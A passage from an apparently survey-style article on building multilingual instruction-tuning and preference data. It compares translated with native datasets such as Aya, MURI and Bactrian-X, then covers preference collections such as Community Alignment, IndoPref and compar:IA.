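The second set covers far more languages, with 200 English prompts that NLLB translated into 101 languages. The prompts come from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. Two reviewers went through 500 candidates and removed those that depended on local knowledge, such as why American football is called football when players mostly use their hands, while keeping questions like "Is art useless?". For the third set, professional editors corrected the translations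 of these prompts into Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. Singh and colleagues advise anyone who tests a model on the uncorrected translations to also report results on one of the other two sets.

Removing local questions makes the translated sets fairer to speakers of different languages. It also removes the questions on which native training data should help most, so a model could do well on all 200 prompts without knowing anything about the places where people speak the language.

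Correcting a translated test can change scores considerably. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) compared machine-translated tests of instruction following with localized versions, and most models scored higher on the localized ones. In one Spanish comparison, the share of instructions followed was 73.7% on the machine translation and 81.4% on the localized text. A mistranslated instruction can make a model look less capable than it is. But Aya 23, a small model with 8 billion parameters, lost about 20 points on the same measure in Arabic when the test was localized, and the paper concludes that machine-translated tests can overestimate ability in more complex cases.

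### How developers made xP3, Okapi and Bactrian-X

The main multilingual instruction datasets of 2022 and 2023 have these faults in different proportions. Much of the text inside xP3's templates was native, but its answers were short, and models trained on it also gave short answers. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) compared the first model trained on the Aya data with mT0, an older model tuned on xP3 alone. On a set of open-ended prompts, mT0's answers averaged 49 characters and the Aya model's averaged 310.

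Okapi used ChatGPT to translate two sets of model-generated English instructions, the 52,000 in Alpaca and 106,000 others. It then trained a separate model for each language, with instruction tuning on the translated Alpaca and reinforcement learning on the rest. Both the prompts and the content of the answers therefore started out in English.

The makers of Bactrian-X translated the prompts of Alpaca and Dolly with Google Translate, but had a GPT model write the answers directly in 52 languages. This is a sensible division of labor, because instruction tuning treats prompts and answers differently. Chen and colleagues, for example, minimize the loss

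$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(Y \mid T(I))$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $T$ puts it into a fixed format and $Y$ is the answer. The model learns to make the words of $Y$ more probable, whereas the words of $I$ are only what it responds to. If a prompt is clumsy, the model learns to cope with clumsy prompts, which may even be useful. If an answer is clumsy, the model learns to write that way. But Bactrian-X still contains only questions that English-language datasets already contained.

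### Newer ways to avoid translated answers

Having a model answer in the target language is now common. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Japanese example in which DeepL translated human-written instructions and two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, answered them.

Developers have another reason to do this when the data includes written-out reasoning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) wanted models to reason in Greek, but found that a translator given a chain of reasoning produced a tidy summary without the false starts and corrections. They therefore translated only the questions and had a commercial model solve them in Greek. They kept only solutions whose final answer matched the known one, usually 60% to 95% of them, depending on the source.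 This filter suits mathematics, but not tasks without a single correct answer, such as writing a letter to a landlord.

Generating answers also requires a model that writes the language well. Philippy, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *LuxInstruct*, found that GPT-4.1-mini could not reliably write Luxembourgish, a language with about 400,000 speakers, although it understood it well enough to extract passages from Luxembourgish text. In such cases it makes sense to start from a text written by a native speaker and work out which question it could answer.

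Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2024), in *MURI*, did this on a large scale. Their main example starts with a Persian passage on heterotopia, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for spaces that are in some way "other". A translation model translates the passage into English, and an English-speaking language model proposes an instruction that the passage could answer, which is to explain the concept as Foucault described it. The translation model then translates the instruction into Persian, and the original passage becomes the answer. Köksal and colleagues discarded instructions that came back in the wrong language and screened the pairs for hate speech. They also removed every instruction containing "summarize" or "translate", because these often referred to a document that wasn't there.

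The resulting dataset has 2.2 million pairs in 200 languages. About 1.7 million come from this procedure, and the rest from the how-to website WikiHow and existing datasets, including xP3. Native speakers checked samples in 13 languages, and Köksal and colleagues describe the text as highly idiomatic in many of them. The procedure also has drawbacks. A bad translation into English can produce an instruction that doesn't fit the passage, and text from web pages can include advertisements and footers. Encyclopedia articles are also odd examples of how a chatbot should answer, even when their language is idiomatic.

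Philippy and colleagues avoided the last translation step by leaving most instructions in English, French or German and using Luxembourgish text only as the answer. They then prompted two Gemma 3 models with four or eight such examples and asked for answers in Luxembourgish. With eight examples, the larger model scored 79.9 for fluency when the example instructions were in English and 76.4 when they were in Luxembourgish. However, a model had written the Luxembourgish instructions, so native ones could still work better. The test also used only 50 instructions, and the examples were in the prompt rather than in the training data.

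### Native and translated data in equal amounts

Comparing two published datasets can't show whether native data are better, because the datasets also differ in size, topics and length of answers. Chen and colleagues controlled for most of these differences. Their native data were Aya's training pairs in Spanish (3,854), Russian (423) and Chinese (3,944). For each language, they also drew the same number of pairs from Aya's English data and translated them, once with Google Translate and once with Command R, a language model from Cohere. All the data thus came from volunteers working under the same guidelines.

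The researchers tuned eight models that had only been pretrained: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Gemma with 2 and 7 billion, and Qwen 1.5 in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion. They tuned each model on one language at a time so that training in another language couldn't influence the result. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

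The table gives average scores for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma models and the two largest Qwen models, calculated from Chen and colleagues' figures for each. The last row is a total for 50 answers, each of which GPT-4-Turbo rated from 1 to 5. The other rows are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Origin of the questions | Task | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
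|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | Russian | Answer a question about an article | 33.3 | 32.6 | 28.9 |
| CMMLU | Chinese | Multiple choice | 58.0 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| XQuAD | English, translated by people | Find the answer in a passage | 29.8 | 22.3 | 21.0 |
| MGSM | English, translated by people | School mathematics | 33.9 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| MMLU | English, translated by ChatGPT | Multiple choice | 49.2 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
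| Open questions | English, translated by people | Write a free answer | 194.9 | 141.6 | 138.9 |

Native data led clearly on XQuAD and the open questions, where the model has to write out an answer. They led slightly on the two tests written by native speakers and on C-Eval, a second Chinese exam. There was no consistent difference on translated mathematics or translated multiple choice. A developer who tested only on those two would probably have concluded that translated data were just as good.

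Native data's lead on open questions is less solid than the table suggests, because it depends on the judge. When Command R+, a larger relative of Command R, judged the same answers, native data were only slightly ahead, and only for the larger models. On 50 questions that users had originally asked in Spanish, Russian or Chinese, native data had no lead with either judge, although one would expect native questions to favor native data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the judges may have learned from translated text, but had no way to check. XQuAD is better evidence because it has known answers.

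### Content or wording

Native and translated pairs in this experiment differ in both content and wording. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues translated the native Chinese and Russian pairs into English and back, which kept the native content but introduced translated wording and two rounds of errors. If wording were the main problem, models trained on these pairs should have done worse than models trained on pairs translated once from English. On the Chinese exam they did better in all ten comparisons (five models and two translation systems). In Russian they did better in four of five comparisons with Google Translate but only two of five with Command R.

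Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge probably does more harm than translation errors. Their figures support a more cautious version of that conclusion. For the four models in the table, the round trip through Google Translate lowered scores on the Chinese exam by 0.9 points, and switching to content from English lowered them by another 1.9. With Command R, the round trip had the larger effect, at 1.3 points compared with 0.9 for the switch. The round trip involves two translations, so it overstates the damage from one, but wording seems to matter too.

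Native pairs also probably teach a model little about China. Chen and colleagues repeated the training with a learning rate 100 times lower, so that each step changed the model far less. The three kinds of data then produced almost identical scores on the Chinese exam. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored about 72 with each, whereas at the normal rate it had scored 72.3 with native data and about 68 with translated data. The simplest explanation is that the model knew the answers from pretraining and that translated data made it somewhat worse at giving them. Chen and colleagues present the lower rate as a way to close the gap on some tests, and it does, but perhaps mainly by preventing the model from learning much from either kind of data. The gap also nearly disappeared on XQuAD, but three of the four models scored lower with native data than they had at the normal rate.

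Random variation is a further reason not to read much into gaps of one or two points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same Greek model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. With a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, the number of runs needed per condition to detect a true difference $\Delta$ with 90% probability is roughly

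$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

By this estimate, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. Chen and colleagues report one score per condition. Their tests may well be more stable than the Greek ones, since much of the Greek variation came from a single logic test. Agreement across several models is also some evidence. The XQuAD result holds for all four models in the table, and the gap is at least 8 points for three of them.

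### How a translated test hides the benefit of native data

If training on native instructions made a model's Spanish more natural and its answers about Spanish-speaking countries more accurate, a multiple-choice test translated from English could miss both improvements. The model only has to pick an option, so the test doesn't measure how naturally it writes. The questions cover what English-speaking examiners wanted to know, so knowledge of Peru, for example, hardly affects the score. Better translation wouldn't help, because the content would stay the same. Chen and colleagues compared ChatGPT's translation of MMLU, a large exam in 57 subjects, with one by professional translators, and the scores were very similar.

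Translated tests can also favour models trained on translated data. If the training and test prompts are both in translationese, the model is tested on the style it was trained on, which differs from how users write. Model judges may add to this bias if their own training leads them to score translationese as normal text.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the benefit of native data becomes easier to see as models improve. For each test they correlated the score with native data with the gap

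$$\Delta S = S_{\text{native}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{\text{Command R}} + S_{\text{Google}})$$

The correlation was very strong for XQuAD and the open questions and weak for the exams. This fits the idea that weak models get most questions wrong whatever their training. But $S_{\text{native}}$ appears in both correlated quantities, so any lucky result with native data raises both and would produce some correlation even if the benefit didn't grow.

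### Splitting a fixed budget between languages

Native instructions are unavailable for most languages, so many developers have to choose between translated data and English alone. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) addressed this choice in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, using equal computing budgets. They translated Alpaca into Bulgarian, Chinese, Czech, Finnish, French, German, Russian and Spanish. If tuning on one language takes $C$ units of compute, tuning a separate model for each of the nine languages, including English, takes $9C$, and so does tuning one model on all nine together. They also tried two options that take only $C$. One was to tune on English and use the model for every language, and the other was to tune on a random sample from all nine languages that was no larger than the English dataset, or roughly 5,800 examples per language.

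Native speakers translated 50 test questions, and GPT-3.5 scored each answer from 1 to 3. The researchers gave answers in the wrong language a zero, because GPT-3.5 sometimes scored them highly. With LoRA tuning, the single multilingual model did at least as well as the separate models in all but 2 of 30 combinations of language and base model. Training all of a model's parameters gave mixed results.

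The low-budget options, English-only tuning and a small multilingual sample, differed much more. Models tuned on English alone did reasonably well in French and Spanish but mostly very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, and they often answered in the wrong language. Models tuned on the small multilingual sample were far more reliable and sometimes matched a model tuned on one language's full dataset. They even beat models tuned on the full multilingual dataset in Bengali and Norwegian, which neither the sample nor the full dataset included. For these older models, a few thousand machine-translated examples were much better than none. The experiment can't show whether native examples would have been better still, because all the non-English data were translated.

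### The Aya model's mixture

Üstün and colleagues had native, templated and translated data to choose from when they trained the Aya model, later known as Aya 101. They started from mT5, a model with 13 billion parameters, and had a budget of 25 million training examples. They tried three ways of dividing it:

| Mixture | Volunteers' pairs | Templated data | Translated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-heavy | 25% | 30% | 45% |
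| Translation-heavy | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Template-heavy | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The template-heavy mixture did best on tests with fixed options, which resemble much of the templated data. On open-ended requests, GPT-4 preferred the translation-heavy model's answers in 47% of cases and the template-heavy model's in 31%, even though the test prompts were native ones from Aya's volunteers. Üstün and colleagues chose the translation-heavy mixture for the final Aya model, so 70% of its training examples came from translations.

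The human-heavy mixture usually had the lowest average scores, but this is weak evidence about the quality of native data. The volunteers had supplied only 199,500 usable pairs, so to make up 25% of the mixture, each pair had to be shown to the model about 31 times, and the model probably began to memorize them. When Üstün and colleagues instead added the sources one at a time, each addition improved the open-ended answers, including the volunteers' pairs, which were added last.

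The translated part was also better suited to a chatbot than the templated part. It included Dolly and ShareGPT-Command, a set of almost 62,000 prompts from ChatGPT users with answers by Cohere's model Command. NLLB had translated this set into 93 languages. The result may therefore reflect the advantage of open-ended data over academic exercises more than any advantage of translation. Professional annotators noticed odd word choices and grammar mistakes in the model's answers, especially in Russian and Serbian, and Üstün and colleagues think errors in the translated training data could be largely responsible.

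### Experiments on newer models

Later experiments have examined parts of the question on stronger models, but without native instructions for comparison. Mora and colleagues translated 10,000 English prompts from real users into each of 12 European languages, including German and Welsh. They had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rewrite the translations to sound more natural. In further versions, the model also adapted the content to the local culture or made the task harder. Gemma wrote all the answers directly in the target language, so only the prompts were translated. The researchers then tuned the base version of Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each version of the data, mixed with other instruction data.

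| Prompts | Global-MMLU (mostly translated exam) | Include44 (local exams) | Mathematics | Wins, difficult requests | Wins, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5 | 47.0 | 56.2 | – | – |
| More natural | 53.1 | 46.9 | 56.5 | 57.7% | 63.8% |
| Culturally adapted | 57.9 | 50.8 | 66.0 | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Harder | 54.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| Half adapted, half harder | 57.2 | 51.8 | 67.3 | 67.7% | 66.9% |

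(Wins are against the model tuned on plain translations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.)

More natural wording hardly changed the exam scores but clearly improved free writing, which is broadly consistent with the 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Changing the content helped everywhere. On Global-MMLU, cultural adaptation added about 7 points on questions that depend on a culture and 2 on the others.

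Adapting prompts to local culture, for example by asking about German Christmas, improved mathematics by almost 10 points, so cultural fit probably doesn't fully explain the gains. Longer answers could explain the gains from the harder prompts, whose answers were more than twice as long, but answers to the adapted prompts were slightly shorter than those to plain translations. Perhaps the rewriting also made the prompts clearer or more varied. Mora and colleagues found that people also preferred the mixed version to plain translation, but they could only ask annotators in two high-resource languages. They also warn that their open-ended test prompts were translations, which may have favored the baseline.

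A large Basque experiment found that translated instructions can matter less than ordinary text. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, tuned Llama 3.1 in 17 ways, varying whether the model also saw 4.3 million Basque documents and whether its instructions were in English, machine-translated Basque or both. About 1,680 Basque speakers compared the answers. The plain documents made the largest difference, raising accuracy by up to 12 points when the model had no other Basque data. Once a model had them, the language of the instructions mattered little. For the 8-billion-parameter version that started from Meta's own instruction-tuned model, the results were:

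| Instructions | Average accuracy on Basque tests | Score from human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62.3 | 1038 |
| Translated Basque | 61.5 | 1050 |
| Both | 62.4 | 1050 |

The human scores have a margin of error of more than 10 points, so the three are practically tied. Sainz and colleagues recommend using both languages because this was the most reliable choice across their other starting models. Their 70-billion-parameter model, trained without any Basque instructions, came close to the leading commercial models of the time in Basque.

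The Basque models were also trained on Basque documents during tuning, and the best of them could already follow instructions. The models that did poorly in 2023 were tuned only on English, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A model apparently needs practice in producing the language, but this practice doesn't have to consist of instructions. The Basque study also supports the case for native tests, because Basque researchers had built from scratch the tests whose rankings agreed particularly well with speakers' preferences.

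### The case for translation and where it fails

The strongest argument for translation is coverage. The Aya organizers used NLLB to translate their chosen datasets into 101 languages, while the volunteers covered 65. Dolly alone yielded 1.6 million training pairs for the Aya model. Nobody has a realistic plan for collecting that many from native speakers of Kyrgyz or Samoan, so without translation there would often be no instructions at all.

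Translation also produces parallel prompts, with the same request in every language. If a model answers a question well in Turkish and badly in Telugu, a developer with parallel prompts can rule out a harder question as the cause. Native collections don't allow this comparison, since the Persian question about the pigeon tower at Meybod has no counterpart in Yoruba. Parallel refusal data would ensure that every language covers at least the harms covered in English, provided the translations are accurate.

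That condition is hardest to meet for languages with the least data. Translation systems learn from text, so a language that lacks instructions because little of it is online usually lacks a good translation system too. Mora and colleagues saw early signs of this in Basque and Welsh, where asking Gemma to make the translated prompts more natural lowered mathematics scores. They say their method would obviously not work for languages that existing models and translation systems barely support.

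Even a perfect translation lacks whatever its source leaves out, such as a Telugu poem or a local rumour. This limit applies to high-resource languages too, and having a model adapt the text to the local culture helps only where the model already has information about the place.

Developers who know these limits tend to combine sources. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes models for Wolof, which has little native text online. The developers compared several translation systems, chose Google Translate, and had native speakers rate the translations from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for the quality of the Wolof. They then mixed the translated instructions with native and bilingual material and tested the models on tasks specific to Wolof. They regard the translations as imperfect training data that is usable but can't replace native text.

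## Surveys of what people prefer in different languages

The Wolof speakers who rated translations from 1 to 5 were judging training material. Speakers can also choose between a finished model's answers, and developers can then train on those choices. How much developers can learn from the choices depends on who chooses and which answers they choose from.

### Two early collections

OpenAssistant, released in April 2023, was an early multilingual preference dataset. Volunteers wrote the requests and answers and ranked the answers. English made up 42.8% of it, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe it as predominantly English and Spanish. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that its quality controls were limited, but that it was the only earlier general-purpose preference dataset they knew of that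 wasn't limited to English. Researchers still use its second release. For example, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses it for tests in seven languages.

PRISM, from 2024, records the background of each of its 1,500 participants, includes demographically balanced groups from the United States and Britain, and concentrates on conversations about values. But only 1% of its 27,172 comparisons are in a language other than English, so it can show how people from different places judge English answers, but not how they would judge answers in their own language.

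### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues, a team based mainly at Meta, wanted to know whether models' answers vary as much as people's preferences do. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was representative of its country by age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also by race.

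Every participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for story ideas, and chose one of four short answers to each. One was the default answer of Meta's model Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three because they expressed different values. Two took opposite positions and one was balanced. Professional translators put the English prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Half of the Indian participants read them in Hindi and half in English.

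Most of the answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and taking part in decisions. A traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular or self-expression one as 1. A person's score was the average over their choices.

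The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels on 80% to 91% of the hand-picked answers, depending on the language and dimension. People's scores varied widely within every country, but almost all of the models' English answers fell in a secular and self-expressive region that contained only 41% of people's scores. The models varied slightly more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values.

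Preferences hardly differed among the five countries, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the everyday, unpolitical prompts. For requests like these, knowing a person's nationality would have helped little in predicting which values they wanted in the answer.

The contrast between people and models is probably less stark than it looks, because the main analysis excludes every case where someone chose Llama's default answer. Americans did so 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Many people were evidently content with the kind of answer models already give. With these choices excluded, a typical American's score on one dimension is based on only about three choices. Someone who chose at random three times would miss the exact middle of the scale about three times in four, so part of the spread among people must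 be noise. Each model's score, by contrast, averages its answers to all the prompts.

When Zhang and colleagues counted the default answers too, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular values. Models rarely write a traditional answer, a finding that doesn't depend on those scores and matters most for anyone building a preference dataset.

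### Why near-identical answers teach a model so little

Dataset makers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt, with a temperature setting that controls how random its word choice is. The wording changes between runs, but the answers often express the same values. When a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o began all four of its answers with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four answers to the survey prompts included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one survival answer.

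A small example shows why this matters. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want secular comfort. Suppose a reader's reward for an answer $y$ to this prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = a\,f(y) + b\,s(y)$$

where $f(y)$ is 1 if the answer mentions faith and 0 if not, and $s(y)$ is 1 if the answer is short and 0 if it is long. Two readers both like short answers a little, with $b = 0.5$. The religious reader has $a = 2$ and the secular reader $a = -2$. In the Bradley-Terry formula, each reader's choice then depends on

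$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = a\,[f(y_1) - f(y_2)] + b\,[s(y_1) - s(y_2)]$$

If neither answer mentions faith, the first term is zero whatever the value of $a$.

| Answers on offer | Religious reader picks the first | Secular reader picks the first |
|---|---|---|
| Short secular, long secular | 62% | 62% |
| Short religious, short secular | 88% | 12% |

A million comparisons like the one in the top row would show that both readers prefer short answers, but would give no information about their preferences on faith. Comparisons like the one in the bottom row are rare if the model seldom mentions faith. If 4% of its answers mention faith, the probability that at least one of four independent answers does is $1 - 0.96^4$, or about 15%.

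Besides varied answers, a dataset must record who made each choice, as PRISM does. If it pools the two readers' choices without this information, the religious answer wins half the time, and a single reward model learns to score both answers equally.

*CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) built preference pairs in eight languages from machine translations that human editors had corrected, with the corrected version as the winner and the original as the loser. In one of the paper's German examples, the editor changed nothing, so the winner and loser are the same sentence. The DPO loss for such a pair is always 0.693, so the model learns nothing from it. The preferences are also only implied, because the editors were fixing translations and nobody asked them which version they would rather read.

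### Asking for four answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a simple remedy they call negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in one output. The model conditions each answer on the previous ones, so it can avoid repeating them.

For the procrastinating user, GPT-4o then produced four answers: an offer to chat, a suggestion to talk through the task, a warning that chatting might be another way to delay, and a defense of slowing down. Across the survey prompts, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

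To test whether this helps training, the researchers had a GPT-4o judge pick whichever answer to a PRISM prompt better fitted a given value. They then trained Llama models on the judge's choices. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the chosen answers and then trained with DPO, beat the original according to the same judge. A figure of 50% means training had no effect.

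| Value to learn | Answers from one model, drawn independently | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | Answers from one model, varied on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using 21 models helped little, because they mostly gave the same kinds of answers. The deliberately varied answers did best in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. The exception was the small model with only ten examples of survival values in its prompt and no training.

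The experiment is good evidence that uniform answers prevent a model from learning a preference, because the judge's preference was known and consistent and the model still failed to learn it. It is weaker evidence for the remedy, since Zhang and colleagues tested only two dimensions of values, as they acknowledge, and PRISM's prompts are almost all in English. The remedy is also limited to positions the model has learned.

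### The 233,319 released comparisons

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset that anyone can download. Its 233,319 comparisons come from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, not from the 15,000 people in the survey. The annotators were hired through a data-labelling platform in 2025 and paid 28 to 90 US dollars an hour. India had the most annotators (1,192) and France the fewest (505). About 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi.

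Annotators chose one of four answers and then continued the conversation with their own prompts, for two to four turns in all. In the first turn, three answers were deliberately varied and the fourth was Llama's default. Annotators were asked to follow their own taste and ignore what the company might value. A "comparison" seems to mean one choice among four, since the median annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations. If so, the dataset yields about 700,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

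At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. The dataset also links each choice to an annotator and includes a written reason for 44% of the choices.

These annotators are much less representative than the survey participants. They all needed some English, because they had to read the instructions and give their reasons in it. In every country most annotators had a university-level education, and in India 69% were men. People over 55 had such trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues therefore marked out a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative.

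### IndoPref, a native dataset in one language

A model wrote Community Alignment's ready-made prompts in English, and people then translated them. For *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) avoided translation altogether by having fluent speakers write or adapt 522 prompts in Indonesian. The prompts cover ten domains: analysis, brainstorming, coding, creative writing, logic, mathematics, open questions, safety, summarization and translation. Five models, including GPT-4o and Aya Expanse, answered each prompt.

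Two separate groups of native speakers rated every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and for fluency, and chose an overall favourite. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. Both values are very high, but they cover only the ratings. The choice of a favourite is more a matter of taste, and two people who agree that both answers are relevant and fluent can still prefer different ones.

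The ratings produced 4,099 pairs, which are public. Wiyono and colleagues tested how often 12 models could predict which answer people preferred. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 74.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Several models exceeded 80% on creative writing and open questions, but scores on translation ranged from 41% to 61%. When the judging instructions were also in Indonesian, GPT-4.1's score fell from 69.8% to 63.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed.

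The dataset is small, with about 50 prompts per domain, and Wiyono and colleagues say that the annotators were few and came from a narrow range of backgrounds. "Native" describes the language of the prompts and of the annotators. Models wrote the answers, and their Indonesian may well show the influence of English, so the favourite in a set is only the best of the five models' answers.

### Hired raters in many languages

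Other recent datasets cover more languages with fewer comparisons in each. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages other than English, as part of a larger, openly licensed dataset. Three to five fluent annotators from a translation company judged each pair on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". Chinese accounts for 30% of these comparisons and Indonesian for only 2%, or about 170. The prompts came from people who had shared their ChatGPT conversations, so the languages reflect who used ChatGPT before April 2023. None of the 13 languages has very little digital text.

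Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgments per pair that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even these three differed strongly. This filtering makes sense for training a reward model, which needs a clear signal, but it also removes the cases in which speakers of the same language want different things and inflates the reported agreement between annotators.

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) released *MENLO*, a public dataset of 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, or about 137 pairs per variety if split evenly. They treated European and South American Spanish as separate varieties, and recruited native speakers from each variety's region. One prompt asks how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering, with the country filled in for each variety. At least three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the preferences are derived from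 those ratings. The raters followed detailed written criteria, so the dataset records how native an answer seems by a shared standard, whereas Community Alignment records personal taste.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest text collection for Indian languages, comparing 30 models in ten languages, including Hindi and Odia. The raters were employed by Karya, a data company that focuses on rural and marginalized communities, and they worked on smartphones and explained their choices aloud. Three people judged each of 21,690 pairs of responses, and the team said it would release the data. But there were only 20 prompts per language, half of them about local culture, so all 4,180 Hindi comparisons concern the same 20 questions. That is enough to rank models on those questions but not to learn what Hindi speakers want in general.

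Larger collections in Indian languages are feasible. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) gathered over 120,000 comparisons from more than 1,900 native raters in ten of these languages, although the raters judged synthetic speech, not the content of answers.

Human preference datasets in African languages seem to be much rarer. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project to build language tutors, used model-generated preference pairs. However, native speakers of ten African languages scored 100 of the tutors' answers, mostly higher than GPT-5.2 did.

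### Public voting sites

An organization can collect preferences without hiring people by opening a website where visitors vote. The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate have run such a site, compar:IA, since October 2024. Visitors type any request, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and say which they prefer. The site then reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy they used. Visitors need no account and receive no payment.

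*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes and reactions by February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French. The team leaves out the roughly 5% of conversations that seem to contain personal data and publishes the rest under an open licence, but the answers from commercial models and some others may not be used for training. The team has begun to adapt the site to other European languages, starting with Danish, and hopes for tens of thousands of votes in each language.

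LMArena, the best-known commercial site of this type, is more international. Its latest public release contains 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, with 126 language labels, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). In India, a research group at IIT Madras opened a similar site in November 2025. IANS's *Google Cloud powers IIT Madras' Indic Arena* describes the site as a test of language, context and safety. According to AI4Bharat's *Indic LLM-Arena*, it also accepts requests that mix languages, which the Aya organizers excluded from their data. The group planned to publish a ranking once the site had enough votes.

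| Dataset | Who chose | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pariksha | Karya workers across India | 10 Indian languages | 21,690 pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | Hired fluent speakers | 13 | 8,063 pairs |
| MENLO | Native speakers from each region | 47 varieties | 6,423 pairs |
| IndoPref | Two groups of native speakers | Indonesian | 4,099 pairs |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 hired annotators | 5, including English | 233,319 choices among four |
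| compar:IA, July 2026 release | Visitors to a public site | Mostly French | About 208,000 votes and reactions |

### Whose preferences a vote records

LMArena publishes no information about its voters, so *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) could group them only by the language of their prompts. Language is a poor proxy for where voters live. A vote on a Spanish prompt could come from someone in Madrid or Lima, or from someone learning Spanish in Ohio. An Indian who uses a chatbot in English may have more in common with a neighbour who uses Hindi than with an English speaker in Texas.

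Knowing a person's country would not be enough to tell what they prefer either. If the survey by Zhang and colleagues is right, the values people want from everyday answers vary far more within a country than the averages vary between the five countries. Indonesia has more than 700 languages, and many of its people speak Indonesian as a second language, so a preference recorded in Indonesian could reflect any of many local cultures. A developer who trains a model on a single set of "Indonesian" or "French" preferences risks replacing a global average with a national one.

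Volunteers and hired annotators also differ from the population. Visitors to compar:IA tend to be interested in AI already, and many arrive through schools and universities. A national digital-skills programme alone expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site in 2026. Termignon and colleagues collect no ages or occupations, so nobody can reweight the votes to correct for this. But these visitors ask their own questions, while the representative samples in the YouGov survey judged translated answers to other people's questions. No large collection yet combines a representative sample with native prompts.

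### Preference, truth and safety

People can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 French votes from compar:IA, controlling for which model wrote each answer. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text than their rivals had 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about a 53% chance in an otherwise even contest. Answers with a more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds. The link with bold text was much weaker in multi-turn conversations.

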